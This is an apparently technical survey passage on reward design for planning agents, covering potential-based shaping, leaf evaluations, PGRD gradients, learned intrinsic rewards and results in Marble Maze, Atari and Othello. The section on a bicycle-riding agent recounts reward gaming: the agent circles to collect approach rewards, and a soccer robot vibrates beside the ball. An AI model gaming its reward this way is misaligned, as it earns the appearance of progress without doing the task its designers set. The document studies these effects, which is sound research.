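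Bratman and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing two kinds of benefit. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward function leads the agent to earn more objective reward than it would by pursuing the objective reward directly, regardless of how much computation it takes to find that function. The foraging experiments show weak mitigation. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent still earns more when the search counts toward the same limit on computation. Weak mitigation can be enough in practice if the agent uses the reward for so long that the computation used in the search is negligible by comparison.

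To test for strong mitigation, the researchers built agents with two parts. A "critic" tries out reward functions and evaluates them by the objective reward they bring in, and an "actor" plans with the one the critic supplies. Some critics treated the choice from a fixed list of reward functions as a multi-armed bandit problem, keeping each choice in place for a while so that its effect could show. Others used PGRD, which gradually adjusts the weights of a bonus during play. The researchers measured computing time per decision, including the critic's share, and compared the best two-part agent with the best conventional agent within the same time limit.

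In a small foraging world with planning depths from 3 to 11, the two-part agents outperformed conventional agents when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, a conventional agent could search deeply enough, and at depth 11 it played optimally. UCT planners in a larger world showed the same pattern. With a correct model, learning a reward helped below about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents also had to learn their model, the two-part agents did better at every setting tested, partly because the bonus made them explore, which improved the model.

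Learning a reward did not always help. In a taxi world, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, no single reward function on the critic's list helped much, and a critic that searched for one did badly. A critic that chose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting subgoals, beat the conventional agents at time limits below about 4 milliseconds. It did poorly when the actor also had to learn its model, possibly because the actor kept changing while the critic was evaluating it.

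The largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. The bonus was a weighted sum over the squares, with a learned weight for each, and the opponent was a fixed UCT player. When the two-part and conventional agents both used a planning depth of 25 and 500 samples, the two-part agent took nearly twice as long per move. But at equal time per move, the two-part agents scored higher because they played better with shallower searches and fewer samples.

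These results answer the objection on running time, but they do not include the human effort of choosing the features, some of which contained useful knowledge. In the small foraging world, for example, one feature was the bird's distance from the food. The conventional agents also planned on the objective reward alone, and did not use the same features and computing time to learn a leaf evaluation (an estimate of the future return added where the search stops), which is the more usual way to help a search that cannot look far enough ahead.

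## What a bonus can correct that an evaluation at the end of the search cannot

Claude Shannon described leaf evaluation in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. The program does not follow every game to its end. It stops after a few moves and adds an estimate of how good the resulting position is. For a search that starts in state s₀ and stops in state s_H, the return of one sample becomes

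r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·L(s_H)

where L(s) is the estimated future return from state s. The obvious ideal for L is V*, the return that a perfect player would earn from each state onward. With V* at the leaves, full finite-horizon planning has no error left, and the agent plays perfectly even if it looks only one step ahead. Computing V* means solving the game, so in practice designers use estimates.

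A leaf evaluation changes a sample's return only at the last step, while a reward bonus can change it at every step. Whether this is useful depends on where the search goes wrong. The easiest way to compare the two is through potential-based shaping, a restricted kind of bonus that researchers devised to speed up learning without changing the goal. In a search that stops early, it has the same effect as a leaf evaluation.

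### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because a beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach the goal by chance, the agent received a reward for moving towards it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that, with this reward, the agent rode in small circles and never reached the goal. The same paper mentions a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

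An agent can gain reward by circling if the bonus counts approach but not retreat. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that starts 50 metres from the goal, comes within 48 metres and returns to 50 earns 2 points, and the agent can repeat it forever. Riding straight to the goal earns 50 points once. If the agent also loses 1 point for each metre it moves away, the loop earns nothing.

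### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to the height of a landscape. The agent earns a bonus for climbing and loses it on the way down.

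The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever potential the designer chooses. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along an endless course of play. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every course of play that starts in s₀. (This assumes that γ is below 1 and that the potentials stay within fixed limits.) *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the result in terms of Q*(s,a), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing perfectly afterwards:

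Q* with the bonus = Q* without it − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action stays the best.

The individual bonuses can still look wrong. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still 50 metres away receives 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 points at every step, apparently for doing nothing. Over an endless future, those bonuses have a discounted total of 50, the same as for an agent that rides from there to the goal and stays, however long the ride takes. The bonuses therefore give standing still no advantage, and the agent that reaches the goal scores higher because of the reward for reaching it.

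Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward could make a suboptimal policy look optimal, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Some other bonuses can still be harmless. For instance, the 2-point penalty on a fatal move leaves the best policy unchanged because the move was already bad. But the designer has to know that about the game, which isn't necessary when the bonus is based on a potential.

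Potential-based shaping can still change how long an agent takes to learn. Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both also choose actions with the same probabilities, if those probabilities depend only on differences between the estimates. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience corrects. If the initial estimates are too low, a learner may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem before it finds the goal. In a deterministic environment, that number is polynomial if the estimates start too high.

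The original guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many current systems revise their bonuses during learning, for example when novelty wears off. Later work extends shaping to such novelty bonuses.

### What remains when the search stops

In an endless course of play, every potential except the first cancels. A search that stops after H steps has one more left over. With a depth of three and a potential L, the discounted bonuses are

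(γL(s₁) − L(s₀)) + γ(γL(s₂) − L(s₁)) + γ²(γL(s₃) − L(s₂)) = γ³L(s₃) − L(s₀)

The terms in L(s₁) and L(s₂) cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. At any depth H,

return with shaping = ordinary return + γ^H·L(s_H) − L(s₀)

The first two terms on the right are the return with a leaf evaluation L. The third is the same for every sample, because every sample starts in the current state. Sorg and colleagues conclude that each leaf evaluation has a potential-based bonus that produces the same behaviour, and vice versa. The constant could affect an approximate search, but it does not affect the planners they study. In UCT, for example, the potential shifts the average of every action in a state s by −L(s), so the selection rule picks the same action.

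The leftover term can make an agent prefer the wrong outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The agent earns nothing for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so it should choose the second. But the potentials are 1,000 for the first and 10 for the second, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With the bonus, the first final state is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever play ends, so that the last bonus subtracts whatever the potential had added along the way.

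In a planner, that remedy would remove the leftover potential, which is the term that helps. The search stops before the real game does, and the leftover potential stands in for the part of the game that the search does not cover. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues use it deliberately for planners that cannot observe the full state. They add information about the quality of the planner's beliefs to the reward to improve its decisions without a deeper search.

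Potential-based shaping changes the behaviour of a limited search, and a bad potential can make that behaviour worse. The theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and a limited search may never find that policy.

### Two paths to the same square

A leaf evaluation cannot distinguish two samples with the same start state, end state, depth and objective reward. Sorg and colleagues use this to prove that unrestricted bonuses can express preferences that leaf evaluations and potentials cannot.

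Suppose an agent can get from square A to square C in two steps, through either B or D, and neither path earns any objective reward. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for A, 10 for B, −10 for D and 5 for C. B's potential is much higher than D's, but the discounted bonuses add up to the same total on both paths.

| Path | Bonus for the first step | Discounted bonus for the second step | Total |
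|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A → B → C | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 − 10) = −4.95 | 2.05 |
| A → D → C | 0.9 × (−10) − 2 = −11 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 5 + 10) = 13.05 | 2.05 |

The totals for the paths through B and D both equal 0.81 × L(C) − L(A), whatever the potentials of B and D. An unrestricted bonus can give the paths different totals. For example, a penalty of 1 for entering D gives the path through B a total of 0 and the path through D a total of −1.

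The difference between a bonus and a leaf evaluation matters only when more than one path leads to the same state. If each state had only one path to it, its leaf value could include everything that had happened on the way there, and a leaf evaluation could imitate any bonus. In a grid or a video game, though, many sequences of moves lead to the same place.

The same example shows the drawback of the extra freedom. Suppose D contains half a point of real score, which makes the path through D the better one. A planner with unlimited depth and computation would take that path if it used the objective reward or any potential, however low the potential of D. With the penalty of 1, the path through D is worth −0.5 and the planner takes the path through B. A potential does not change which policy is best, because the agent gets back at the next step whatever it lost by entering D. For the same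 reason, a potential cannot repair an estimate that went wrong in the middle of the tree. The penalty is never refunded, so it can repair such an estimate, but it can also change which policy is best.

A leaf value is multiplied by γ^H, so its influence shrinks as the planning depth H grows, and in a deep enough search the rewards along the way will outweigh a bad one. An unrestricted bonus at the first step, however, counts in full at any depth. When a faster computer allows deeper search, a designer can usually keep an old leaf evaluation without much risk but should retest an old bonus.

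### Which errors each correction reaches

For full finite-horizon planning, the extra freedom brings no benefit, because V* at the leaves already removes its only error.

Sparse Sampling and UCT also make errors above the leaves, from noisy samples and, in UCT, from search control bias. Sorg and colleagues argue that V* has little or nothing to do with these errors, because it describes only what happens after the leaf. A designer could choose leaf values that compensate for some of them, so the best leaf values for such a planner may differ from V*. But a leaf value depends only on where a sample ends, while a bonus can act at the step where the estimate goes wrong.

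### Leaf values and bonuses in Marble Maze

To test this argument, Sorg and colleagues used Marble Maze, the five-by-five grid where Sparse Sampling with exact leaf values did better at depth one than at depth three. They placed the eight pits at random and put the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent earns 1 point each time it reaches the goal, which takes at least eight moves. Both the goal and the pits send it back to the start. In the version for Sparse Sampling, a move fails with probability 0.2, and the agent slides to one side or the other instead. The agents estimated these probabilities from experience.

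The researchers compared four ways to help the planner:

- an unrestricted bonus, which PGRD adjusted during play to raise the objective reward
- leaf values that PGRD adjusted in the same way, in the form of a potential
- leaf values from SARSA(λ), a standard learning algorithm that estimates future return from the objective reward
- the exact values V*, which the researchers computed for each maze.

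Sparse Sampling drew two outcomes per action and searched to depths from 1 to 4. The agents with learned bonuses did better than those with learned leaf values at every depth and ended close to optimal play. The agents with leaf values from SARSA(λ) came second, and those with leaf values from PGRD came last.

For UCT, the researchers made every move succeed, to separate the effect of poor early samples from that of moves that can fail. UCT used 100 samples per decision and planning depths from 1 to 15. The learned bonuses again led to nearly optimal play at every depth. Leaf values, whether exact or from PGRD, gave better results at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, the values from PGRD also outperformed the exact ones, so a state's true value is not always the best one to use at a leaf.

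Exact values are correct at any depth, but they can do worse in a deeper tree because more noisy steps separate them from the decision. Consider a square from which two moves are possible, each with a 10% chance of sliding into a pit. With two sampled outcomes per move, a move appears safe 81% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Sparse Sampling takes the better-looking move, and at least one of the two looks safe about 96% of the time. The search therefore almost always treats the square as safe, although both moves are risky. At depth one, only the immediate move depends on sampling, and the exact values already include the risk of later slips. A depth-three search replaces two further steps of exact knowledge with optimistic estimates of this kind.

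In UCT, poor play between the root and the leaf makes it hard to judge the first move. A sample that wanders for fifteen steps will often fall into a pit and go back to the start, whatever its first move was. Even the exact value at the leaf is then nearly useless for judging that move, because it measures a position reached by careless play. A penalty for entering a pit, or a bonus for each step along a good route, makes the better samples stand out and draws later samples towards them.

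The experiment may make the advantage of bonuses look larger or more general than it is. The best leaf values cannot do worse than V*, because V* is one of the options. Yet in the Sparse Sampling test, the leaf values that PGRD found did worse than SARSA(λ)'s estimates of V*. PGRD had probably not found the best leaf values, so part of the leaf values' shortfall reflects the difficulty of learning them rather than a limit on what they can do. The fall in performance with exact values is stronger evidence of such a limit, because those values contain no learning error.

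The bonus was also very flexible. It was a table with a separate entry for each combination of state, action and next state. With 25 squares and four moves, that makes 2,500 entries, although most of the combinations can never occur, compared with 25 for a leaf evaluation. The table could therefore specify what to do in every square, so the near-optimal play at every depth shows that a bonus can correct these errors when nothing restricts its form. A game with too many states to list would need a much more compact bonus, and the maze results do not show how much of the advantage it would keep.

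### Learned leaf values in AlphaZero and MuZero

The most successful game-playing searches of the past decade rely on leaf values learned by a neural network. AlphaZero plays against itself and trains its network to predict the final result from each position. MuZero does the same but also learns its own model of the game.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, describe how MuZero's search works. Each sample moves down the tree until it reaches a state that is not yet in it. There is no random play from that point. The network estimates the value *v* of the new state, and the search passes the rewards so far plus the discounted *v* back up the path. The network also supplies P(s,a), a prior probability for each action, which guides the next samples. The search picks the action with the largest value of

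Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of samples that have chosen an action in state *s* and N(s,a) is the number that chose *a*.

The learned value addresses the early stop, to the extent that the network's estimate is accurate, and removes the noise of random play. The prior reduces search control bias because the early samples already follow moves that looked good in past games. However, Q is still an average over every sample that took the action, including those that went on to play badly. The telescoping argument holds for samples of any length, so a learned *v*, like any other leaf evaluation, cannot favour one of two paths that lead to the same state with the same rewards in the same number of steps. The prior acts inside the tree, but it changes which moves the search tries without changing what they are worth.

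Search depth still seems to matter even when leaf values are good. OptionZero adds "options" to MuZero, which are sequences of moves that the search can take in a single step, so it can look further ahead with the same number of samples. Across 26 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, MuZero averaged 923%, while OptionZero averaged 1,054% with options of up to three moves and 1,026% with options of up to six. The gain may not come from depth alone, since options also concentrate the search on sequences to which the network assigns high probability.

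### Strong play and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

Learned values and priors can produce superhuman play and still leave errors. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) looks for such errors in Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a solver can determine the best moves. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with all the squares below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned square in the upper left corner loses.

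The researchers trained small versions of AlphaZero from scratch, with 700 games of self-play in each training round and ten rounds for Chomp. They also trained a version with an additional term in the training loss that pushes the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. For each version, they checked 60 complete games of self-play and positions they had reached by random moves.

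| Game | Training | Games without an error | Moves that matched the solver | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With added loss | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With added loss | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
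| Connect Four | With added loss | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero chose a wrong first move. On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, in the games that Kong and colleagues show, it chose the solver's move on every winning turn. Square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The rectangular boards have no rule this simple, and AlphaZero did not learn the winning moves through self-play.

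The added loss worked best on the 10×11 board, where the agent got a perfect score, but that score covers only positions that arose in its own games. From random positions on the same board, the agent still missed the best move in 6 of 35 cases. In Connect Four, the added loss delayed the average first error from about the second move to about the sixth, but the agent still played no perfect games.

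Kong and colleagues gave the network a perfect solver's answers during training, which is possible only for a game that already has such a solver. They left the rewards, the search procedure and the training targets for the value estimates unchanged. The result therefore does not show whether a bonus would have fixed the errors, or whether most of them came from the leaf values or from the search above the leaves.

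The study identifies one way self-play can mislead the value network. AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the final result, so if a player in a lost position wins because the opponent makes a mistake, that position goes into the training data as a win. In the test games of plain AlphaZero, the player to move went on to win from 4% of the lost positions in 10×11 Chomp and 14% of those in Connect Four. With the added loss term, the share fell to zero in 10×11 Chomp but rose to 17% in Connect Four.

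## How a bonus function is learned from play

Exhaustive search found the rewards for thirst and for half-open boxes, but it is impractical once a bonus has more than a handful of adjustable numbers. The Marble Maze table has 2,500 entries, and even if each entry could take only two values, there would be 2²⁵⁰⁰ tables to try. PGRD, the algorithm that filled in that table, starts from a single reward function and adjusts all its numbers slightly as the agent plays. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) presented it in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* as the first algorithm to improve a reward function during a single agent's lifetime.

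### Treating a reward function as a policy

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters of a policy, often the weights of a neural network. It estimates from play how a slight increase in each parameter would change the expected return, then moves every parameter in the direction that raises the return. A planner works out its actions afresh in every state instead of using a policy with its own parameters. But those actions depend on the reward function, and a small change in the bonus slightly changes the value that the planner gives each action. Sorg and colleagues therefore treat the parameters of the bonus as the parameters of the agent's policy.

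To learn the bonus, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design) estimates how the objective return changes with the action probabilities, as any policy-gradient method does, and calculates how those probabilities change with the bonus. The second calculation traces the effect of each reward through the search. Neu and Szepesvári showed in 2007 that this calculation closely resembles planning, so the agent can do both in one pass.

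At a planning depth of zero, the planner does not use its model and rates each action by its immediate internal reward. PGRD is then the same as OLPOMDP, an existing policy-gradient method. At greater depths, the planner searches with its model, and the bonus only has to account for what that search cannot compute.

A flexible enough bonus could supply everything. Suppose the designer wants a planner with unlimited depth to give each action in each state some chosen value C(s,a). The reward that produces those values is

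R(s,a) = C(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max_b C(s′,b), summed over the next states s′

where P is the planner's model. The subtracted term is exactly what the planner will add when it looks ahead. Since C can be anything, some reward function leads the planner to any desired policy, even if its model is wrong. The drawback is that the right reward depends on P and γ, so a reward that suits one model can produce quite different behaviour with another.

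### From the search to the update

The 2010 version used a weighted sum of features that the researchers chose by hand. Guo and colleagues replaced this sum with a convolutional neural network, a kind of network that learns its own features from images. Its input is the last four screens, which the program shrinks to 84 by 84 pixels and converts to grey. Two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units follow, and the output is one bonus for each action. If η stands for all the network's weights, the internal reward is

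R^I(s,a;η) = CNN(s,a;η) + R^O(s,a)

UCT runs its usual search with this reward, so the average return of each action at the root now depends on η:

Q^I(s,a,0;η) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_h γ^h R^I(s_h^i, a_h^i; η)

Here *i* runs over the *n* samples that started with *a*, *h* runs over the steps from 0 to H−1, and s_h^i and a_h^i are the state and action at step *h* of sample *i*.

During training, the agent does not simply take the action with the highest value. It draws one at random with probabilities

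μ(a|s;η) = exp Q^I(s,a,0;η) / Σ_b exp Q^I(s,b,0;η)

This formula, called a softmax, favours higher values but gives every action some chance. The randomness lets the agent find out whether an action with a slightly lower value leads to a better score. It also makes the gradient possible, because a small change in the bonus usually doesn't change which action has the highest value but always shifts the probabilities a little. After training, the agent goes back to taking the highest-valued action.

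A temperature parameter, which the formula above leaves out, controls how strongly the softmax favours the higher-valued action. In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues multiplied all the values by 100, so an action whose original value was 0.01 higher than another's was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

After the agent acts, it observes the objective reward r_t and updates two running totals, each with one entry for every weight in the network:

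e_(t+1) = β e_t + ∇_η μ(a_t|s_t;η) / μ(a_t|s_t;η)

g_(t+1) = g_t + (r_t − b) e_(t+1)

The fraction is the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. It shows which changes to the weights would have made that action more likely. The *eligibility trace*, e, is a decaying sum of these gradients, and g is the running estimate of how each weight affects the score. The baseline, b, is the running average of the objective reward.

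The original PGRD changes the bonus after every step. The deep version waits until the end of a game, then passes g to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of the step for each weight. Because training changes only the bonus, and not the search, its depth or its number of samples, any improvement during training comes from the bonus.

### One gradient step in numbers

To find the gradient of an action's probability, the algorithm needs to know how much each reward in the search tree contributed to it. For the reward at step *h* of a sample that began with action *b*, the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability is

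(1 − μ(b|s)) · γ^h / n(b) if the agent took *b*, and −μ(b|s) · γ^h / n(b) if it took another action

where n(b) is the number of samples that began with *b*.

Suppose the agent can go left or right, and UCT has sampled five courses of play through each. Both actions have the same average return, so each has a probability of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent happens to go left. For a bonus two steps down one of the left courses, the derivative is

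(1 − 0.5) × 0.99² / 5 = +0.098

and for a bonus at the same depth on one of the right courses it is

−0.5 × 0.99² / 5 = −0.098

We can check the first figure by raising that bonus by 0.1. The return of its course then rises by 0.098, and the average over the five left courses rises by about 0.02. The probability of going left rises from 0.5 to about 0.505, so its logarithm rises by about 0.0098, which is 0.098 times the change in the bonus.

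The network gives the same bonus to a state and action in every sample where they occur, so the derivatives from those samples are added together. If the state and action occur two steps down three of the left courses and one of the right courses, the total is 3 × 0.098 − 0.098 = 0.196. If they occur at that depth on all ten courses, the total is zero, because raising the bonus would help both root actions equally. The algorithm therefore learns only from differences between the courses that follow one root action and those that follow another.

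Whether going left was a good idea depends on the objective reward. Suppose the trace was empty before this move and the baseline is 0.2. If the agent scores 1 point, the bonus with a derivative of 0.196 receives a gradient of 0.8 × 0.196 = 0.157, so it tends to rise. If the agent scores nothing, the gradient is −0.2 × 0.196 = −0.039, and the bonus tends to fall. Later rewards add more terms to the gradient while the move remains in the trace.

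### Delayed points and noisy gradients

The trace lets a short search benefit from points scored beyond its planning depth. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.99, so a move still gets about 37% of the credit for a point that arrives 100 decisions later. Their agent chooses an action every fourth frame, so those 100 decisions cover 400 frames, four times the depth of the search. If a move tends to lead to a loss of points after 300 frames, the algorithm can lower the bonuses on the courses that favoured that move. The next time the agent plans in a similar state, the penalty is within the search's depth.

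Baxter and Bartlett introduced the method of estimating gradients with a fading trace in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*. Its one free parameter, β, trades bias against variance. Raising β reduces bias by including more of a move's delayed consequences, but increases variance because the move also gets credit or blame for more later rewards it did not cause.

Noise in PGRD's gradient estimates caused little trouble in small grid worlds. With a neural network, however, Guo and colleagues found that the original PGRD could make the weights diverge, which they attributed to the high variance of those estimates. They therefore added the baseline Weaver and Tao proposed in 2001.

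Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose going left earns 11 points and going right earns 10, and the agent picks either with probability 0.5. Let the parameter be the value of going left, so the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 if the agent goes left and −0.5 if it goes right. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 after a left move and 10 × (−0.5) = −5 after a right move. The average, 0.25, correctly favours going left, but the individual estimates are large and opposite in sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after a left move and −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 after a right move, so the average is unchanged and the estimate no longer depends on which move the agent made.

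The baseline is less harmless in a game that can end early. The algorithm subtracts b from the reward at every step the agent survives, so when the average reward is positive, the baseline acts as a small penalty for surviving and slightly favours shorter games. Guo and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. It is probably a minor drawback given that the weights no longer diverge, but they report no measurements with and without the baseline that would show its size.

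### What the gradient leaves out

A bonus changes both which courses of play UCT samples and the returns of those courses. PGRD's gradient includes only the change in returns and treats the set of samples as fixed.

The part the gradient leaves out can be large. Suppose again that a move has one good continuation, worth 10, and three worthless ones. If four out of ten samples follow the good continuation, the move's average is 4. With the same samples, a bonus of 4 on the good continuation would raise the average to 5.6. But the bonus also draws more samples to that continuation. If seven out of ten now follow it, the average is 9.8. The gradient accounts for only 1.6 of the 5.8 points gained. The change in sampling can also work against the bonus, as when a bonus on a poor continuation draws samples away from a good one.

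Sorg and colleagues justify the omission by pointing out that UCT converges, so with unlimited samples it no longer matters how the search distributed them. This argument is weak at 100 samples per decision, the number used in both Marble Maze and the Atari games. Sparse Sampling avoids the problem because it draws its whole tree from the model before applying any rewards. The random tree can then be treated as part of the environment, which let the researchers prove that PGRD converges, generally to a local optimum. They have no such proof for UCT. The nearly optimal play in Marble Maze is evidence that the approximate gradient can still work well, at least when every transition has its own bonus.

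### PGRD in small worlds

The first experiments tested PGRD in the foraging world with three corridors, where the bird now never had to look more than six steps ahead to find the worm. The reward function started as the objective reward. At every planning depth below six, birds that adapted their reward eventually ate more worms than birds that did not, though both kept improving their model. At depth six, the objective reward was already good enough, and adapting it made no difference.

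The form of the bonus also mattered. When it had a separate entry for each observation and action, birds approached optimal play at every search depth. A more compact bonus, with a few features based on recency as in the earlier foraging experiments, led to optimal play faster at depths of three to five but fell short at depths below three, where the search was too shallow to make up for the bonus's limits.

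In another test, Sorg and colleagues gave the birds a model without the walls between the corridors. As the formula for R predicts, a full table of bonuses eventually made up for the error at every planning depth. But learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and the bird that did not plan learned fastest. A planner with a bad model first has to learn a bonus that cancels the model's mistakes.

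When the worm was invisible until the bird stood on it, planning did better than not planning only if the agent also adapted its reward; otherwise it did worse. In Acrobot, an agent that looked six steps ahead and adapted its reward did best, outperforming OLPOMDP. These experiments show that PGRD can find useful rewards within a few thousand steps in small worlds, or tens of thousands with a bad model. But the researchers chose the learning rate separately for each planning depth, which an agent with only one lifetime could not do.

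### Bonuses for agents that do not search

Most agents that learn to play Atari games have no emulator to plan with. They use a neural network that maps the screen directly to action probabilities, and adjust its weights by policy gradient. A bonus affects such an agent's behavior only by changing these weight updates, so it can influence later actions but not the immediate one.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended PGRD's idea to these agents with an algorithm called LIRPG. The agent has a policy network with weights θ and a bonus network with weights η. After a stretch of play, it first updates the policy to earn more internal reward, meaning the score plus λ times the bonus:

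θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J^I(θ)

J^I is the expected internal return and α is the size of the step. The new weights θ′ depend on η, because a different bonus would have led to a different update. The chain rule from calculus then gives the effect of the bonus on the expected objective return J^O:

∇_η J^O(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J^O(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The algorithm compares the change in the policy that would raise the score with the change that a larger bonus would cause. It raises the bonus if the two point in the same direction and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. Researchers call the gradient used for this update a *meta-gradient* because it is taken through another learning step.

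Strictly, the agent would have to play again with θ′ to estimate the first factor. To save time, LIRPG reuses the old stretch of play and corrects for the change in policy by dividing by the old policy's action probabilities. LIRPG also evaluates a bonus only by its effect on the next update, so it would miss the benefit of a bonus that hurts that update but helps the tenth.

The researchers added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient agent, and trained it on 15 Atari games, for five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with learned bonuses scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, with a human-normalised improvement of more than 10% on nine of them. In every game except Space Invaders and Asterix, it also scored higher than an agent that received a small constant bonus for each step it survived.

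These results are weaker than they look because the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another setting and plotted the best results, while plain A2C kept its default settings. If they tried all 24 combinations on each game and the bonus had no effect, the best combination would still beat A2C about 24 times out of 25, and would do so on all 15 games with a probability of about 0.54. Beating A2C on every game is therefore not much evidence that the bonus helps. The size of the larger improvements is stronger evidence, though choosing the best setting inflates that too.

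A second set of experiments avoids most of this problem. It used five simulated robots that learn to walk or hop in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with the same settings for all five. To make the task harder, the researchers gave the agent its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, learned bonuses clearly improved the standard agent on four robots and made it worse on the fifth, Ant.

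In another experiment, the policy was trained on the bonus alone, and the objective reward was used only to train the bonus network. Performance was similar on three of the robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have taught these robots to move forward, so the learned bonus must contain a good deal of information about the task.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

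LIRPG learns the bonus while the agent is learning the task, so the agent has little time to benefit from it. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from Michigan and DeepMind, instead trains one reward function across many agents. Each agent starts with a random policy and faces a new version of a task. It learns only from the internal reward, never directly from the objective reward. When its lifetime ends, its policy is discarded and only the reward function carries over. This resembles the evolutionary account behind the optimal reward problem, but with gradients instead of natural selection shaping the reward function.

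The reward comes from a recurrent network, which has a memory. It receives the agent's whole history, including the objective rewards from earlier episodes, so it can reward a place on the first visit and stop rewarding it later. Zheng and colleagues train the network to maximise the *lifetime return*, the discounted sum of objective rewards over all the agent's episodes.

A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace a gradient through, so the algorithm follows the effect of the reward through only five updates. It then uses a second network to estimate how much objective reward the rest of the lifetime will bring. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward function 200,000 times. They tested it on four small grid worlds.

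| Task | What the agent faces | Episodes per lifetime | Behaviour under the learned reward |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays in one place for the whole lifetime | 200 | Searches new places until it finds the goal, then keeps returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects whose values differ from one lifetime to the next | 50 | Tries A and C, avoids B, then repeats the better choice |
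| Key-Box | Three boxes that open only with a key, all in new places each episode | 5,000 | Fetches the key, then opens boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | Objects A and C, which swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Commits less to the current favourite shortly before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the lifetime return matters. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. An agent that always picks C averages 0.25 per episode, or 12.5 over its 50 episodes. An agent that tries A once and C once, then sticks with the better of the two, averages about 0.40 in each of the remaining 48 episodes and earns about 19 in total. But in the episode where it tries A, it earns nothing on average and loses points half the time. Trying A therefore lowers the expected return of that episode, so a reward function trained to maximize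 single-episode returns discourages it.

In the experiments, replacing the lifetime return with the episode return hurt performance in every task except Empty Rooms, and removing the network's memory hurt it in all four. In Key-Box, agents trained on the objective reward alone never learned to open a box.

That last comparison is unfair because only the learned reward was trained on experience from many previous lifetimes. RL², which carries over a whole recurrent policy instead of a reward, is a fairer comparison, and it outperformed the learned reward. Its agents already knew how to move around the grid at the start of each lifetime, while agents with the learned reward had to relearn this every time.

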